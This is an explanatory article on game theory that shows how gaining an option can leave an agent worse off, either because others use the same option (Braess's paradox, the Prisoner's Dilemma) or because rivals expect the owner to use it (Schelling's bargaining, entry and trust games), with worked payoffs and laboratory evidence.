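# Two ways extra options hurt in strategic settings: harm from use and harm from lost commitment

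## When can an extra option hurt the agent who has it?

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. One of its odder findings is that gaining an option can leave an agent worse off, even if the agent reasons perfectly. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions to pursue a goal: a person, a firm, a country, or software acting for one of them. An option is an action the agent can take, whether or not it ever does.

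An extra option can hurt an agent only when that agent deals with other agents. *The Paradox of Commitment* (2014), a post on a game theory blog, states that more options can never leave someone worse off when they face only nature, but can in a game. This happens in two different ways, and both are easier to understand after seeing why an agent acting alone is safe.

### Why a lone agent cannot lose

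Suppose a diner has a menu of three dishes. The soup is worth 4 to her, the salad 5 and the fish 7, so she orders the fish. Adding a curry to the menu doesn't make her worse off, whether or not she prefers it to the fish. If the curry is worth 9 to her, she orders it and gains 2. If it is worth 6, she still orders the fish and gets 7.

The general version is just as short. Let A be the old menu, let B be a longer menu that contains everything in A, and let u(x) be the value of dish x to the diner. Then

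max u(x) over B ≥ max u(x) over A

because the best dish on the short menu is still there on the long one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Harmful Options*, puts the intuition informally: someone who gets the offer of a worse alternative can simply go on doing what they were doing. He adds that this holds only for extremely idealized reasoners. The diner has to choose without error, which includes knowing what each dish is worth to her, and the argument needs three further assumptions.

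One is free disposal, meaning that she can ignore the curry and be exactly where she was before. This fails more often than one might expect. In *Against the Right to Die*, an essay on euthanasia, the philosopher David Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before it arrives, the guest is absent by default. Afterwards he can come or refuse, and refusing is a different outcome from being absent without an invitation. The invitation has added two outcomes and removed one, so the new menu doesn't contain the old menu and the inequality above doesn't apply.

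The argument also assumes that thinking takes no time or effort, but a real reasoner spends both on every option it considers. Yudkowsky points out that anyone could write an invincible chess program in one line if the only legal move were the winning one. Finally, the argument assumes that the agent faces no temptation. A diner who has sworn off sugar, and who will either give in to the cake or spend the evening resisting it, has good reason to prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve cake.

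Psychologists study whether long menus tire people out or leave them regretting what they passed up, and the evidence is mixed. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, cites a review of 50 studies with an average effect of virtually zero. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found a significant effect once they took moderating factors into account. Choice overload and regret come from the limits of human minds, whereas the harms discussed here can affect an agent without those limits.

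### Where the proof breaks

The proof also assumes that adding a dish changes nothing else for the diner, so the fish is worth 7 both before and after the curry is added. This assumption is easy to miss because it is so natural in a restaurant.

Other agents, however, can respond to what they expect an agent to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's mass and the slope of the ground don't depend on anyone's plans, but the person may step aside or hit back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do.

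The value of an action x now depends on the other agent's action y as well, so u(x) becomes u(x, y). The old proof still holds for any fixed y. But the other agent may respond to the longer menu by switching from y to a different action z, even if the first agent never uses the new option. The extra option hurts the first agent if the best u(x, z) on the new menu is lower than the best u(x, y) on the old one, and in general either can be larger.

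### The basic concepts

A game is any situation in which at least one agent can do its best only by anticipating how others will respond. Crossing a river is a game when an armed pursuer waits at one of the bridges, but not when the only danger is rocks falling from a cliff. The agents in a game are its players, and a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player.

The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates most of the other terms. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, police hold two robbers and make each the same offer. If one confesses and the other refuses, the confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both refuse, they get two years each on a lesser charge. The payoffs are 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten years. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the prisoner who picks the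 row.

| | Partner confesses | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Confess** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Refuse** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A best response is an action that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any other, given what the other players do. Confessing is the best response whether the partner refuses or confesses, since it yields 4 rather than 3 in the first case and 2 rather than 0 in the second.

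A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would be happier if both refused. Some games have several equilibria, which may give an agent different outcomes. Each game in this section has only one, which keeps the comparisons simple.

In sequential play, one player sees the other's move before choosing. Players can then reason backwards, working out what the last mover would do in each situation and using that to determine the move before it. Suppose the two prisoners agree to refuse, and the first is to do so where the second can see him. If the first refuses, the second gets 4 by confessing and 3 by refusing, so he confesses. The first can foresee this, so he breaks the agreement and confesses at the outset.

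An externality is a side effect of one agent's action on the well-being of others that the agent has no self-interested reason to consider. When one prisoner refuses to confess, her partner's confessing lowers her payoff from 3 to 0, and the partner's own payoff does not reflect that loss.

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others believe because the agent will be unable or unwilling to break it. The standard example, given in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), is a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they won't retreat. Such tactics work when the commitment can't be undone or when undoing it would badly hurt the agent, and neither was true of the prisoners' agreement.

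### Two ways to lose

Externality-driven harm is loss that arises because other agents use an option that they too were given. Before the police made their offer, neither prisoner could confess, so each was heading for two years and a payoff of 3. Once both had the offer, both confessed and ended up with a payoff of 2. Each was hurt because her partner also had the option and used it, not because she had it herself. If only one of them had received the offer, she would have confessed and walked free with a payoff of 4. The same thing happens when a new road attracts so many drivers that all of their journeys get longer.

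Commitment-driven harm is loss an agent suffers because others expect it to use an option it has and act on that expectation. Velleman borrows Gerald Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who would rather not be able to open the safe. If the cashier can open it, he is worth robbing, because he will open it at gunpoint. He will be right to do so, but he would have been better off never having had the option.

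*The Paradox of Commitment* describes a one-sided version of the prisoners' problem with numerical payoffs. Player 1 can honour a deal or cheat, and player 2 can trust or hold back. These labels are new, but the payoffs come from the post.

| | Player 2 trusts | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 honours** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 cheats** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If player 1 cannot cheat, player 2 does better by trusting (3 rather than 0), and both players get 3. Once player 1 can cheat, it does better by cheating whatever player 2 does (4 rather than 3 if player 2 trusts, 2 rather than 0 if player 2 holds back). Player 2 can work this out, so it holds back to get 2 rather than 1, and both players get 2. Player 2's options are the same in both versions, so player 1 loses a third of its payoff purely because it gained an option.

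The loss can be far bigger than that. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, suggest building an example from the Traveler's Dilemma. In the usual version, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other. If the first traveller can only claim 100, the second does best by claiming 99, and the first receives 97. If the first can also claim 99, the second claims 98, and the first receives 96. The claims keep falling as lower ones become available. When both travellers can choose from the full range, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2.

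Player 1 goes on to use the new option, but an option can do harm even if no one uses it. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his account of bargaining on options of this kind. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, found simulated markets in which a new AI model helps one side and hurts the other even though neither ends up using it, because a regulator changes the rules in response to what the two sides could do with it.

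Part of the lone diner's guarantee survives in two-player games. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that gaining options never lowers the payoff a player can secure against the worst the opponent might do, or the payoff a player can get by moving first and publicly committing to a plan. Only the equilibrium payoff, where neither player can commit, can fall. This fits the name "commitment-driven", since a player who could credibly promise not to use the new option would not be hurt by having it.

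An agent's resolve not to use an extra option protects it only if others can tell that it has that resolve. In Newcomb's Problem, a highly reliable predictor puts a million dollars in box B only if it foresees that the chooser will take B alone, while box A always holds a thousand. Someone who can only take B finds the million. If they can also take both boxes, and are the kind of person who would, they find B empty. Yudkowsky's view is roughly that an ideal reasoner shouldn't need outside help to bind itself here. It wouldn't regret the extra option, because it would still take B alone, and the predictor would foresee that. But player 2 in the trust game can't foresee what player 1 will do. An honest player 1 and a dishonest one look the same to player 2, so good intentions alone don't get player 1 its 3 back.

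### Why it matters which one it is

Payoffs for the prisoners and the trust game's players all fell from 3 to 2, so we can't tell from the size of the loss which harm caused it. The two harms differ in what happens when someone tries to undo them.

In unilateral removal, one agent visibly and irreversibly gives up an option while the others keep theirs. If player 1 does this in the trust game, say by signing a contract that makes cheating impossible, player 2 goes back to trusting and player 1 gets 3 again. This works only if player 2 can see that the option is gone. *The Paradox of Commitment* gives the example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a doomsday machine that responds automatically to any nuclear attack but tell no one about it, so it deters nobody.

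Now suppose one of the prisoners does the same and makes herself unable to confess. Her partner still does best by confessing, and goes free. She gets ten years, and her payoff drops from 2 to 0. The prisoners need joint removal, where all agents give up the option together. That would return both payoffs to 3, but each prisoner would still gain by being the only one who keeps the option.

An agent that suffers from commitment-driven harm has a selfish reason to give up its option and can do so without anyone's permission. An agent that suffers from externality-driven harm has no such reason, even if it wishes the option had never existed. It needs the others to give up their options, and it needs a way to hold them to that. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading of Thomas Hobbes's case for government, people who can't trust one another's promises solve this problem by hiring a ruler to punish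 whoever breaks them.

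## How does an option hurt everyone once everyone uses it?

A new road can make every driver's journey slower, even if the number of drivers stays the same. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this in 1968, in a German paper that Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger translated as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (2005). Braess's paradox is probably the clearest example of externality-driven harm, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to explain the whole mechanism.

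### Eighteen drivers and a free bridge

*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) illustrates the paradox with a network small enough to work out by hand. Eighteen drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, and each wants to minimize her own cost. They can take one of two routes, through point A or through point B.

| Road | Cost to each driver on it |
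|---|---|
| Start to A | 10 times the number of drivers on the road |
| A to destination | 210 |
| Start to B | 210 |
| B to destination | 10 times the number of drivers on the road |

We can think of the two roads with fixed travel times as long and wide, so extra cars never slow traffic. The other two are short and narrow, so each extra car delays the others on the same road.

If n drivers take a route, each pays 10n + 210. With nine drivers on each route, everyone pays 300. This is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched would be the tenth on the other route and pay 310.

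Now suppose the city builds a bridge from A to B that costs nothing to cross. Drivers can then take a third route, along the narrow road to A, over the bridge, and along the narrow road from B. Each driver on this route pays 10 times the number of cars on the first narrow road plus 10 times the number on the second.

A driver who has been going through A uses the first narrow road whether or not she crosses the bridge, so she only has to compare the second half of the journey. The wide road costs 210, while the narrow road from B costs at most 180, even with all 18 drivers on it. The bridge therefore saves her at least 30, whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to a driver who has been going through B, so all 18 take the bridge. Both narrow roads now cost 180, and each driver's total rises from 300 to 360.

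A driver can't escape this by going back to her old route. If she alone refuses to use the bridge, her trip totals 390, with 180 for the narrow road and 210 for the wide one. That is 30 more than if she had used the bridge, though the other 17 drivers each save 10 because the other narrow road has one fewer car. The bridge plays the same role as the offer to confess did for the two prisoners.

Each driver would take the bridge even if she knew nothing about the others' plans. The same effect can occur without any agents. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes a device in which a short, taut string connects two springs, one above the other, with a weight at the bottom. Two longer strings hang slack beside them. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the springs then share the load instead of each carrying all of it. The short string corresponds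 to the bridge, and the distance from the support to the weight corresponds to the travel time.

### Letting only some drivers use the bridge

Comparing no bridge with a bridge for everyone leaves out the cases where only some drivers can use it. The calculation below is new but uses the same network. Suppose only k of the 18 drivers have a pass for the bridge, where k is even so that the drivers without a pass can split equally between the two old routes.

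Each narrow road then carries all k pass holders and half of the other drivers, which makes k + (18 − k)/2 = 9 + k/2 cars. A pass holder uses both narrow roads, and everyone else uses one narrow road and one wide one:

- A pass holder pays 20 × (9 + k/2) = 180 + 10k.
- A driver without a pass pays 10 × (9 + k/2) + 210 = 300 + 5k.
- All 18 together pay k(180 + 10k) + (18 − k)(300 + 5k) = 5400 − 30k + 5k².

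| Pass holders (k) | Each pass holder pays | Each other driver pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 5400 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 5360 |
| 4 | 220 | 320 | 5360 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 5400 |
| 8 | 260 | 340 | 5480 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 5760 |
| 16 | 340 | 380 | 6200 |
| 18 | 360 | – | 6480 |

The bridge lowers the group's total cost when only a few drivers use it, so it isn't a bad road in itself. With either two or four pass holders, the total falls by 40. Drivers without a pass have slightly higher costs than before, but the pass holders gain enough to compensate them.

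With six pass holders, the total is back to 5400, and with any more the group loses. With eight, the pass holders themselves still gain, since each pays 260 rather than 300, and they could truthfully say that the bridge was good for them.

At k = 12, pass holders are no better off than they were before the city built the bridge. With more than 12 pass holders, all 18 drivers are worse off than before the bridge, whether or not they have a pass.

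Even then, every driver wants a pass. With 16 pass holders, the two remaining drivers pay 380 each. If they get passes too, they pay 360, and the cost to the first 16 rises from 340 to 360. More generally, when two more drivers get passes, each of the two gains 100 − 5k, where k is the number of earlier pass holders, and this is positive even for the last pair. So a driver's own pass never hurts her, and her loss comes from other drivers' passes.

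A small trial of the bridge would therefore be misleading. If two drivers tested it, their cost would fall by a third and the total cost would fall too, but these results would not hold with 18 drivers.

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies a closely related situation, in which some drivers learn about extra routes, for example from a navigation device, and others don't. It proves that in one class of simply structured networks, the drivers who receive the information can't end up worse off. For every network outside that class, there are road travel times that leave them worse off. In the pass example, this happens when more than 12 drivers get their passes at once.

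### Why nobody holds back

The harm is easier to see if the drivers start using the bridge one at a time. The first driver to cross swaps a travel time of 210 on the wide road for 100 on the narrow road, which now has ten cars on it. She gains 110 but delays the nine drivers already on that road by 10 each, or 90 in total, so the group gains 20.

The last of the 18 drivers to cross cuts their own cost from 210 to 180, a saving of 30, but adds 10 to the cost of each of the 17 others, so the group loses 140. Both drivers decided by looking at their own saving, which was real in each case. The difference lies entirely in the costs to other people, which neither driver had a reason to consider.

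Externality-driven harm requires three conditions. Using the option must benefit the user, even when others use it too. It must also harm others by more in total than the user gains. Finally, the user must not have to pay for that harm.

The simplest model with these features has N agents. Using the option gives the user a benefit g and costs each of the others c, regardless of how many people use it. Everyone uses the option if g is positive, and each agent's payoff then changes by

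g − (N − 1)c

So the option leaves everyone worse off if (N − 1)c is greater than g. With enough people, this can happen even when c, the harm each user does to each other person, is tiny compared with g, the user's own gain. In this model, if an option hurts everyone at full use, then even the first user harms the others by more in total than she gains. The bridge is different because of crowding. As more drivers cross, the next driver saves less time and delays more people, so total travel time falls at first and only later rises.

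Roughgarden and Tardos make precise, for traffic in general, the condition that people don't bear all the harm their choices cause. An extra car on a road adds its own travel time to the group's total, plus the delay it causes to the cars already there. Selfish drivers respond only to their own travel time. If they also responded to the delay they cause, then under fairly mild assumptions about how traffic slows the roads, their choices would lead to the lowest possible total travel time.

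A toll can make drivers respond to both. Suppose crossing the bridge costs 100 and the city shares the revenue equally among all 18 drivers. In equilibrium, exactly four drivers cross. Each of them pays 220 for the roads and 100 for the toll, for a total of 320, while the others each pay 320 for the roads alone. Each driver gets about 22 back from the city, so everyone pays about 298. That is slightly less than the 300 they paid before there was a bridge, and much less than the 360 they pay when it is free. If the city kept the money, everyone would pay 320, which is better than with the free bridge but worse than with no bridge.

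### The same bridge can help or hurt

Whether the bridge does harm also depends on the number of drivers. With an even number n of drivers and no bridge, each pays 5n + 210. With a free bridge open to everyone and up to 20 drivers, all of them cross and each pays 20n. The two costs are equal at n = 14. The bridge lowers each driver's cost from 260 to 200 when there are 10 drivers, but raises it from 300 to 360 when there are 18.

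Braess's original example has the same pattern. His new road has a delay of its own, and the traffic divides into continuous flows rather than individual cars. At a flow of 2, everyone takes the new road, which cuts the journey from 61 units of time to 52. At a flow of 6, the road lengthens everyone's journey from 83 to 92. At a flow of 20, nobody uses it, and the journey takes 160 with or without it.

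At a flow of 6, only a third of the traffic takes the new road. The other two thirds stay on the old routes and suffer just as much, because they share roads with the traffic that uses the new one. So an option can make everyone worse off even if many don't use it. Enough people do have to use it, though, since the harm comes from the extra traffic.

Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, prove a general version for networks with one start, one destination and delays that rise linearly with traffic. Any set of routes that causes the paradox at some level of traffic must have strictly helped at a lower level. They also cite earlier results that the paradox appears in the classic bridge network only within a limited range of traffic. A planner may therefore be right to open such a route while traffic is light, even though it causes harm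 later, when there are more drivers.

### How large the loss can get

Roughgarden and Tardos measure how much selfish driving can increase total travel time by comparing the total in equilibrium with the lowest total a planner could achieve by assigning every driver a route. The ratio of the first to the second is called the price of anarchy. They prove that it is never more than 4/3 when delays are linear.

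They also show that Braess's paradox can reach this limit. In their example, one unit of traffic travels through a network like the one above. The delay on a narrow road is x, the share of traffic using it, and the delay on a wide road is 1. Everyone's journey takes 3/2 without the bridge and 2 with it. The example with 18 drivers is below the limit, with a ratio of 360/300, or 1.2. With 20 drivers on the same roads, the journey times are 400 with the bridge and 310 without it, a ratio of about 1.29.

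The price of anarchy, which compares the total travel time in equilibrium with the lowest total a planner could achieve, also limits the harm from adding a road. Like the lone diner choosing from a menu, a planner who controls every car can leave a new road unused, so adding it can't raise the planner's lowest total. When delays are linear, the new equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the planner's new lowest total. That new lowest total is no higher than the old one, which is no higher than the old equilibrium total. So with linear delays, adding roads can raise the total travel time by at most a third.

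The bound assumes so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. When there are fewer drivers and each must take a single route, the worst-case ratio for linear delays rises to 2.5.

The assumption that delays are linear matters even more. Real roads often cope well until they are nearly full and then slow down sharply, and Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio has no upper limit if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply. Their example has two roads from start to destination, one with a fixed delay of 1 and one with a delay of x to the power p, where x is the share of traffic using it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, so its delay is 1. If p is large, a planner could move a small fraction of the traffic to the first road and leave almost no delay on the second, so the best average delay is close to 0.

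However, the second road in this example hasn't hurt anyone. Without it, all the traffic would be on the first road, where the delay would also be 1. The drivers have wasted nearly all the benefit the second road could have brought. The price of anarchy counts missed gains as well as losses, so a high value doesn't show that an added option has done harm.

The bridge can still add more than a third to everyone's travel time if delays rise steeply with traffic. If the narrow roads in the bridge network have a delay of x to the power p, the journey takes 1 + (1/2)^p without the bridge and 2 with it. As p grows, the bridge comes close to doubling everyone's travel time.

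### What people do in the laboratory

This assumes that drivers work out what is best for them and do it. People might instead notice that the bridge makes them worse off and learn not to use it, especially if they face the same choice repeatedly.

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, tested this with paid participants. One of their experiments used exactly the network above, with 18 people choosing routes at the same time, 40 times without the bridge and 40 times with it. Some began with the bridge and others without it, but the order didn't affect the routes they chose.

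Without the bridge, the 18 people split almost evenly, averaging 9.02 on one route and 8.98 on the other. With the bridge, an average of 14.82 used it, while 1.72 and 1.47 stayed on the old routes. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which repeats the game with AI agents, reports these averages.

Gisches and Rapoport also report that average choices slowly approached the equilibrium in which all 18 participants cross the bridge, although traffic kept fluctuating from round to round. Experience made the problem worse, because participants could learn from their own results that the bridge was better for them than the alternative, which was true in every round.

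The formulas for k pass holders can roughly estimate the participants' costs. With 14.8 people on the bridge, a bridge user pays about 328 and everyone else about 374, for an average of around 336. The average cost therefore rose by a bit more than half of the predicted increase from 300 to 360. The few who stayed off the bridge kept the average down, but they paid more than those who used it.

This network is simple, so the result may not generalize to others. Gisches and Rapoport ran a larger version with 180 students in ten groups of 18. The basic network had four routes, and adding two free links created two more. In equilibrium, the links raise the cost of a journey from 190 to 240. Each student received 290 per round minus the travel cost, so this 26% increase would halve earnings from 100 to 50.

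The students played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. The researchers chose this order so that earlier experience without the links couldn't lead anyone to avoid the new routes. Five of the groups saw everyone's choices and earnings after each round. In these groups, about 9 of the 18 students took the new routes in the first round, and between 15 and 16 did so in the last. They earned an average of about 57 with the links and 91 without.

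The other five groups learned only how many people had shared their own route and what they themselves had earned. They moved to the new routes more slowly, so they earned about 11% more than the better-informed groups while the links were open. By the last ten rounds the difference had nearly vanished. We should expect this if the loss comes from people successfully pursuing their own interests, because anything that slows them down also delays the harm.

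Gisches and Rapoport list several other experiments in which the effect was statistically significant but weaker. A more basic worry is whether these results carry over to real traffic. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) points out that experimenters make travel cost the only thing participants have reason to care about, whereas nobody knows exactly what real drivers want from a route. A driver who prefers a quiet or familiar road may stay off the bridge even when it would save her time.

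The evidence from actual roads is thinner, and Gisches and Rapoport describe it as mostly anecdotal. Major road improvements in the centre of Stuttgart failed to bring the expected benefits, and an analysis of part of Boston's road network concluded that the paradox is more than an academic curiosity. They also cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that very large random networks with linear delays almost certainly contain some routes whose removal would shorten travel times. Cities don't build their roads at random, though, so we can't infer from the proof how many real roads are like the bridge. The laboratory results support a narrower claim: when using an option benefits the user but harms others, people learn to use it, even as their own earnings drop.

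## How does an option hurt its owner because rivals expect it to be used?

The bridge harms drivers because other drivers cross it, but an option can also harm its owner when nobody else has it. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator's power over a rival may depend on his power to bind himself, and that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller would take less than $16,000 if she had to, so both would prefer a sale at any of many prices to no sale. The buyer's problem is that he can raise his offer. If he says that $16,000 is final, the seller has no reason to believe him, because she knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house.

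Schelling's remedy is an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. Once the seller sees the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Although the bet only adds a possible penalty for the buyer, it saves him $3,000 compared with a price of $19,000.

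Schelling saw the same logic in real negotiations. Union officials may stir up their members before wage talks until the officials couldn't accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. American diplomats can hold firmer when a law limits what they can concede and Congress won't meet in time to change it. He was cautious about these examples because an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic on purpose. The tactic can also prevent a sale, as when the seller commits to accept no less than $19,000 while the buyer commits to pay no more than $16,000.

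In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalls thinking of the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it constantly during five years of work on foreign aid and military negotiations. Two small games show how it works.

### A firm that can share its market

In *ECO316*, a game theory course, Osborne (2017) uses an entry game to answer whether more options are always better. A challenger decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent firm then either tolerates the challenger or fights it, for instance with a price war.

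| Outcome | Challenger's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 1 | 2 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent tolerates it | 2 | 1 |
| Challenger enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

We solve the game by starting from the last move. Once the challenger has entered, the incumbent gets 1 by tolerating the entry and 0 by fighting, so it tolerates the entry. The challenger foresees this and enters, because it gets 2 by entering and 1 by staying out. The incumbent ends up with 1.

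Without the option to tolerate entry, the incumbent would fight any challenger that entered. A fight gives the challenger 0, so it would stay out and the incumbent would get 2. The option therefore halves the incumbent's payoff, even though using it is the incumbent's best choice once the challenger has entered.

The incumbent can't deter a challenger who understands the payoffs just by announcing that it will fight. The threat is empty because once the challenger has entered, the incumbent does better by not fighting. It is still a Nash equilibrium for the challenger to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight. The challenger would lose by entering if the incumbent carried out its plan, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight as long as nobody enters.

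Game theorists rule out such threats by requiring each choice to be the best one when the time comes to make it, even in situations that never arise. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives Schelling much of the credit for this work. Most game theorists of the 1950s studied what groups could achieve by cooperating, and assumed that promises and threats would be carried out. Schelling's examples depended on who moves when and who knows what, so game theorists had to extend the theory to handle them.

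Osborne also considers the challenger, who wants the incumbent to have a peaceful way out. This matches Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy an escape route.

Even an option to reconsider can hurt its owner. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit per unit is 60 minus their total output. If firm 1 moves first, its best choice is to produce 30. Firm 2 responds with 15, and firm 1 earns 450. Firm 1 would then like to cut its output to 22.5, which would raise its profit to about 506.

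Suppose firm 1 can change its output after seeing firm 2's. Then firm 2 has no reason to take firm 1's original 30 seriously, so it produces 30 itself. Firm 1's best response is to cut back to 15, so the option to revise halves its profit to 225.

### A seller who can cheat

The incumbent uses the option that hurts it, as player 1 did in the trust game. If the trusting side moves first, the harmful option can go unused. Suppose a buyer decides whether to pay in advance for goods, and a seller then decides whether to deliver them.

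| Outcome | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 | 1 |
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3 | 3 |
| Buyer pays, seller cheats | 0 | 4 |

As before, both sides get 3 if cheating is impossible. If the seller can cheat, the buyer expects her to, because cheating would give her 4 instead of 3. He therefore keeps his money, and both get 1. The option to cheat reduces the seller's payoff by two thirds even though she never uses it. Someone looking for fraud in this market wouldn't find any, because the loss comes from trades that don't happen.

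The two games also differ in whether the other player wants the option removed. The buyer loses as much as the seller does from her having the option, so he would help her give it up. The challenger gains from the incumbent's option and would try to stop the incumbent from giving it up.

### What has to be true for the harm to occur

We can find the conditions by changing one feature of the game between the buyer and the seller at a time.

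The option hurts the seller only if the buyer knows about it. If he wrongly believes that she can't cheat, he pays, she cheats, and she gets 4. So the ability to cheat raises her payoff by 1 when it is secret and lowers it by 2 when it is known. Giving up an option also helps only if the rival knows about it, which is the problem with the secret doomsday machine. Schelling describes a commitment hidden from the rival as a needless surrender of flexibility.

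For the option to hurt the seller, the buyer must also think she is likely enough to use it. If he thinks she will cheat with probability q, he expects 3(1 − q) from paying, which is more than the 1 he gets from not paying as long as q is below two thirds. A rational buyer bases q on the seller's incentives. If bad reviews reduced her payoff from cheating to 2, she would deliver, and her ability to cheat would do no harm.

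Economists didn't apply this condition consistently at first. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms keep idle capacity to deter newcomers. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, from Athens University of Economics and Business, Avinash Dixit showed that this result depended on an equilibrium that wasn't subgame perfect. A newcomer who thinks through the incumbent's incentives has no reason to fear capacity the incumbent wouldn't want to use.

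The buyer must also be able to refuse to trade, or the option to cheat doesn't hurt the seller. If an earlier contract obliges him to pay whatever happens, she again gets 4.

Finally, the option hurts the seller only if she has no credible way to renounce it. Suppose she can leave someone a deposit that she forfeits if she cheats. Any deposit above 1 makes cheating worth less than 3, so the buyer pays, she delivers, and she gets her deposit back.

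Such arrangements work only if the third party refuses to cancel them. Schelling points out that in the house example, the seller could offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to cancel it and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The holder gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he is better off accepting.

A modern alternative is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that its creator can't stop once it is running. Smart contracts let honest sellers commit themselves, but they can also make threats credible. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) analyses an escrow scheme in which a seller can deploy a program that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item he actually received, which costs the buyer his deposit.

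### Direct and strategic effects

Economists who study competition between firms have a standard way of separating what an investment does for a firm from what it does to the firm's rivals. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979) starts from the point that an established firm can influence a newcomer's view of what will happen after entry. Princeton University's *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games* sets out the general version. Player 1 chooses an investment K, both players see it, and they then choose actions x₁ and x₂. If F is player 1's payoff, a small increase in K changes it by

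dF/dK = ∂F/∂K + (∂F/∂x₂)(dx₂/dK)

The direct effect, ∂F/∂K, is the change in player 1's payoff if player 2 doesn't change its action. The strategic effect is the rest of the change, which comes from player 2's response. Player 1's own action changes too, but it was already the best one available, so a small change in it makes no difference to the payoff.

An entirely new option isn't a small change, so the calculation below counts the owner's own adjustment as part of the direct effect.

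| New option | Payoff before | Payoff if the rival doesn't respond | Payoff once the rival responds | Direct effect | Strategic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller can cheat | 3 | 4 | 1 | +1 | −3 |
| Incumbent can tolerate entry | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Firm 1 can revise its output | 450 | 506 | 225 | +56 | −281 |

The direct effect of an extra option can't be negative for an ideal reasoner who is free to ignore it, because when the rival's action is held fixed, the owner faces a one-person choice. Commitment-driven harm therefore occurs exactly when the strategic effect is negative and outweighs the direct gain. A firm that tests a new option on rivals who don't yet know about it will measure only the direct effect.

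The strategic effect can also be positive. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent can first spend 0.5 on a bigger factory. The factory raises its payoff from fighting to 1.2 from 0, before subtracting the 0.5, and changes nothing else. The incumbent would now rather fight than tolerate entry, so the challenger stays out and the incumbent gets 1.5 instead of 1. If the challenger had entered anyway, the incumbent would have gotten only 0.7. The direct effect of the factory is therefore −0.3, and the strategic effect is +0.8.

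The sign depends on whether the investment makes player 1 more or less aggressive and on how player 2 reacts to aggression. An action is aggressive here if it lowers the other player's payoff. Economists call the players' actions strategic substitutes if player 2 becomes less aggressive when player 1 becomes more aggressive, and strategic complements if player 2 becomes more aggressive too. The names in quotation marks come from a 1984 article by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

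| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment makes player 1 more aggressive** | Positive: invest more ("top dog") | Negative: invest less ("puppy dog") |
| **Investment makes player 1 less aggressive** | Negative: invest less ("lean and hungry") | Positive: invest more ("fat cat") |

The seller and the incumbent are in different cells. The seller is more dangerous to deal with because she can cheat, so the buyer protects himself by refusing to trade. She is a puppy dog and should look harmless. Being able to tolerate entry makes the incumbent less dangerous, and the challenger takes advantage of that, so the incumbent should stay lean and hungry. We therefore can't predict whether an option will hurt its owner just from whether it makes the owner look stronger or weaker.

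How firms compete also matters. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's slides on strategic investment, actions are usually substitutes when firms choose quantities and complements when they choose prices. So the same cost-cutting machine may make rivals retreat in one industry and start a price war in another.

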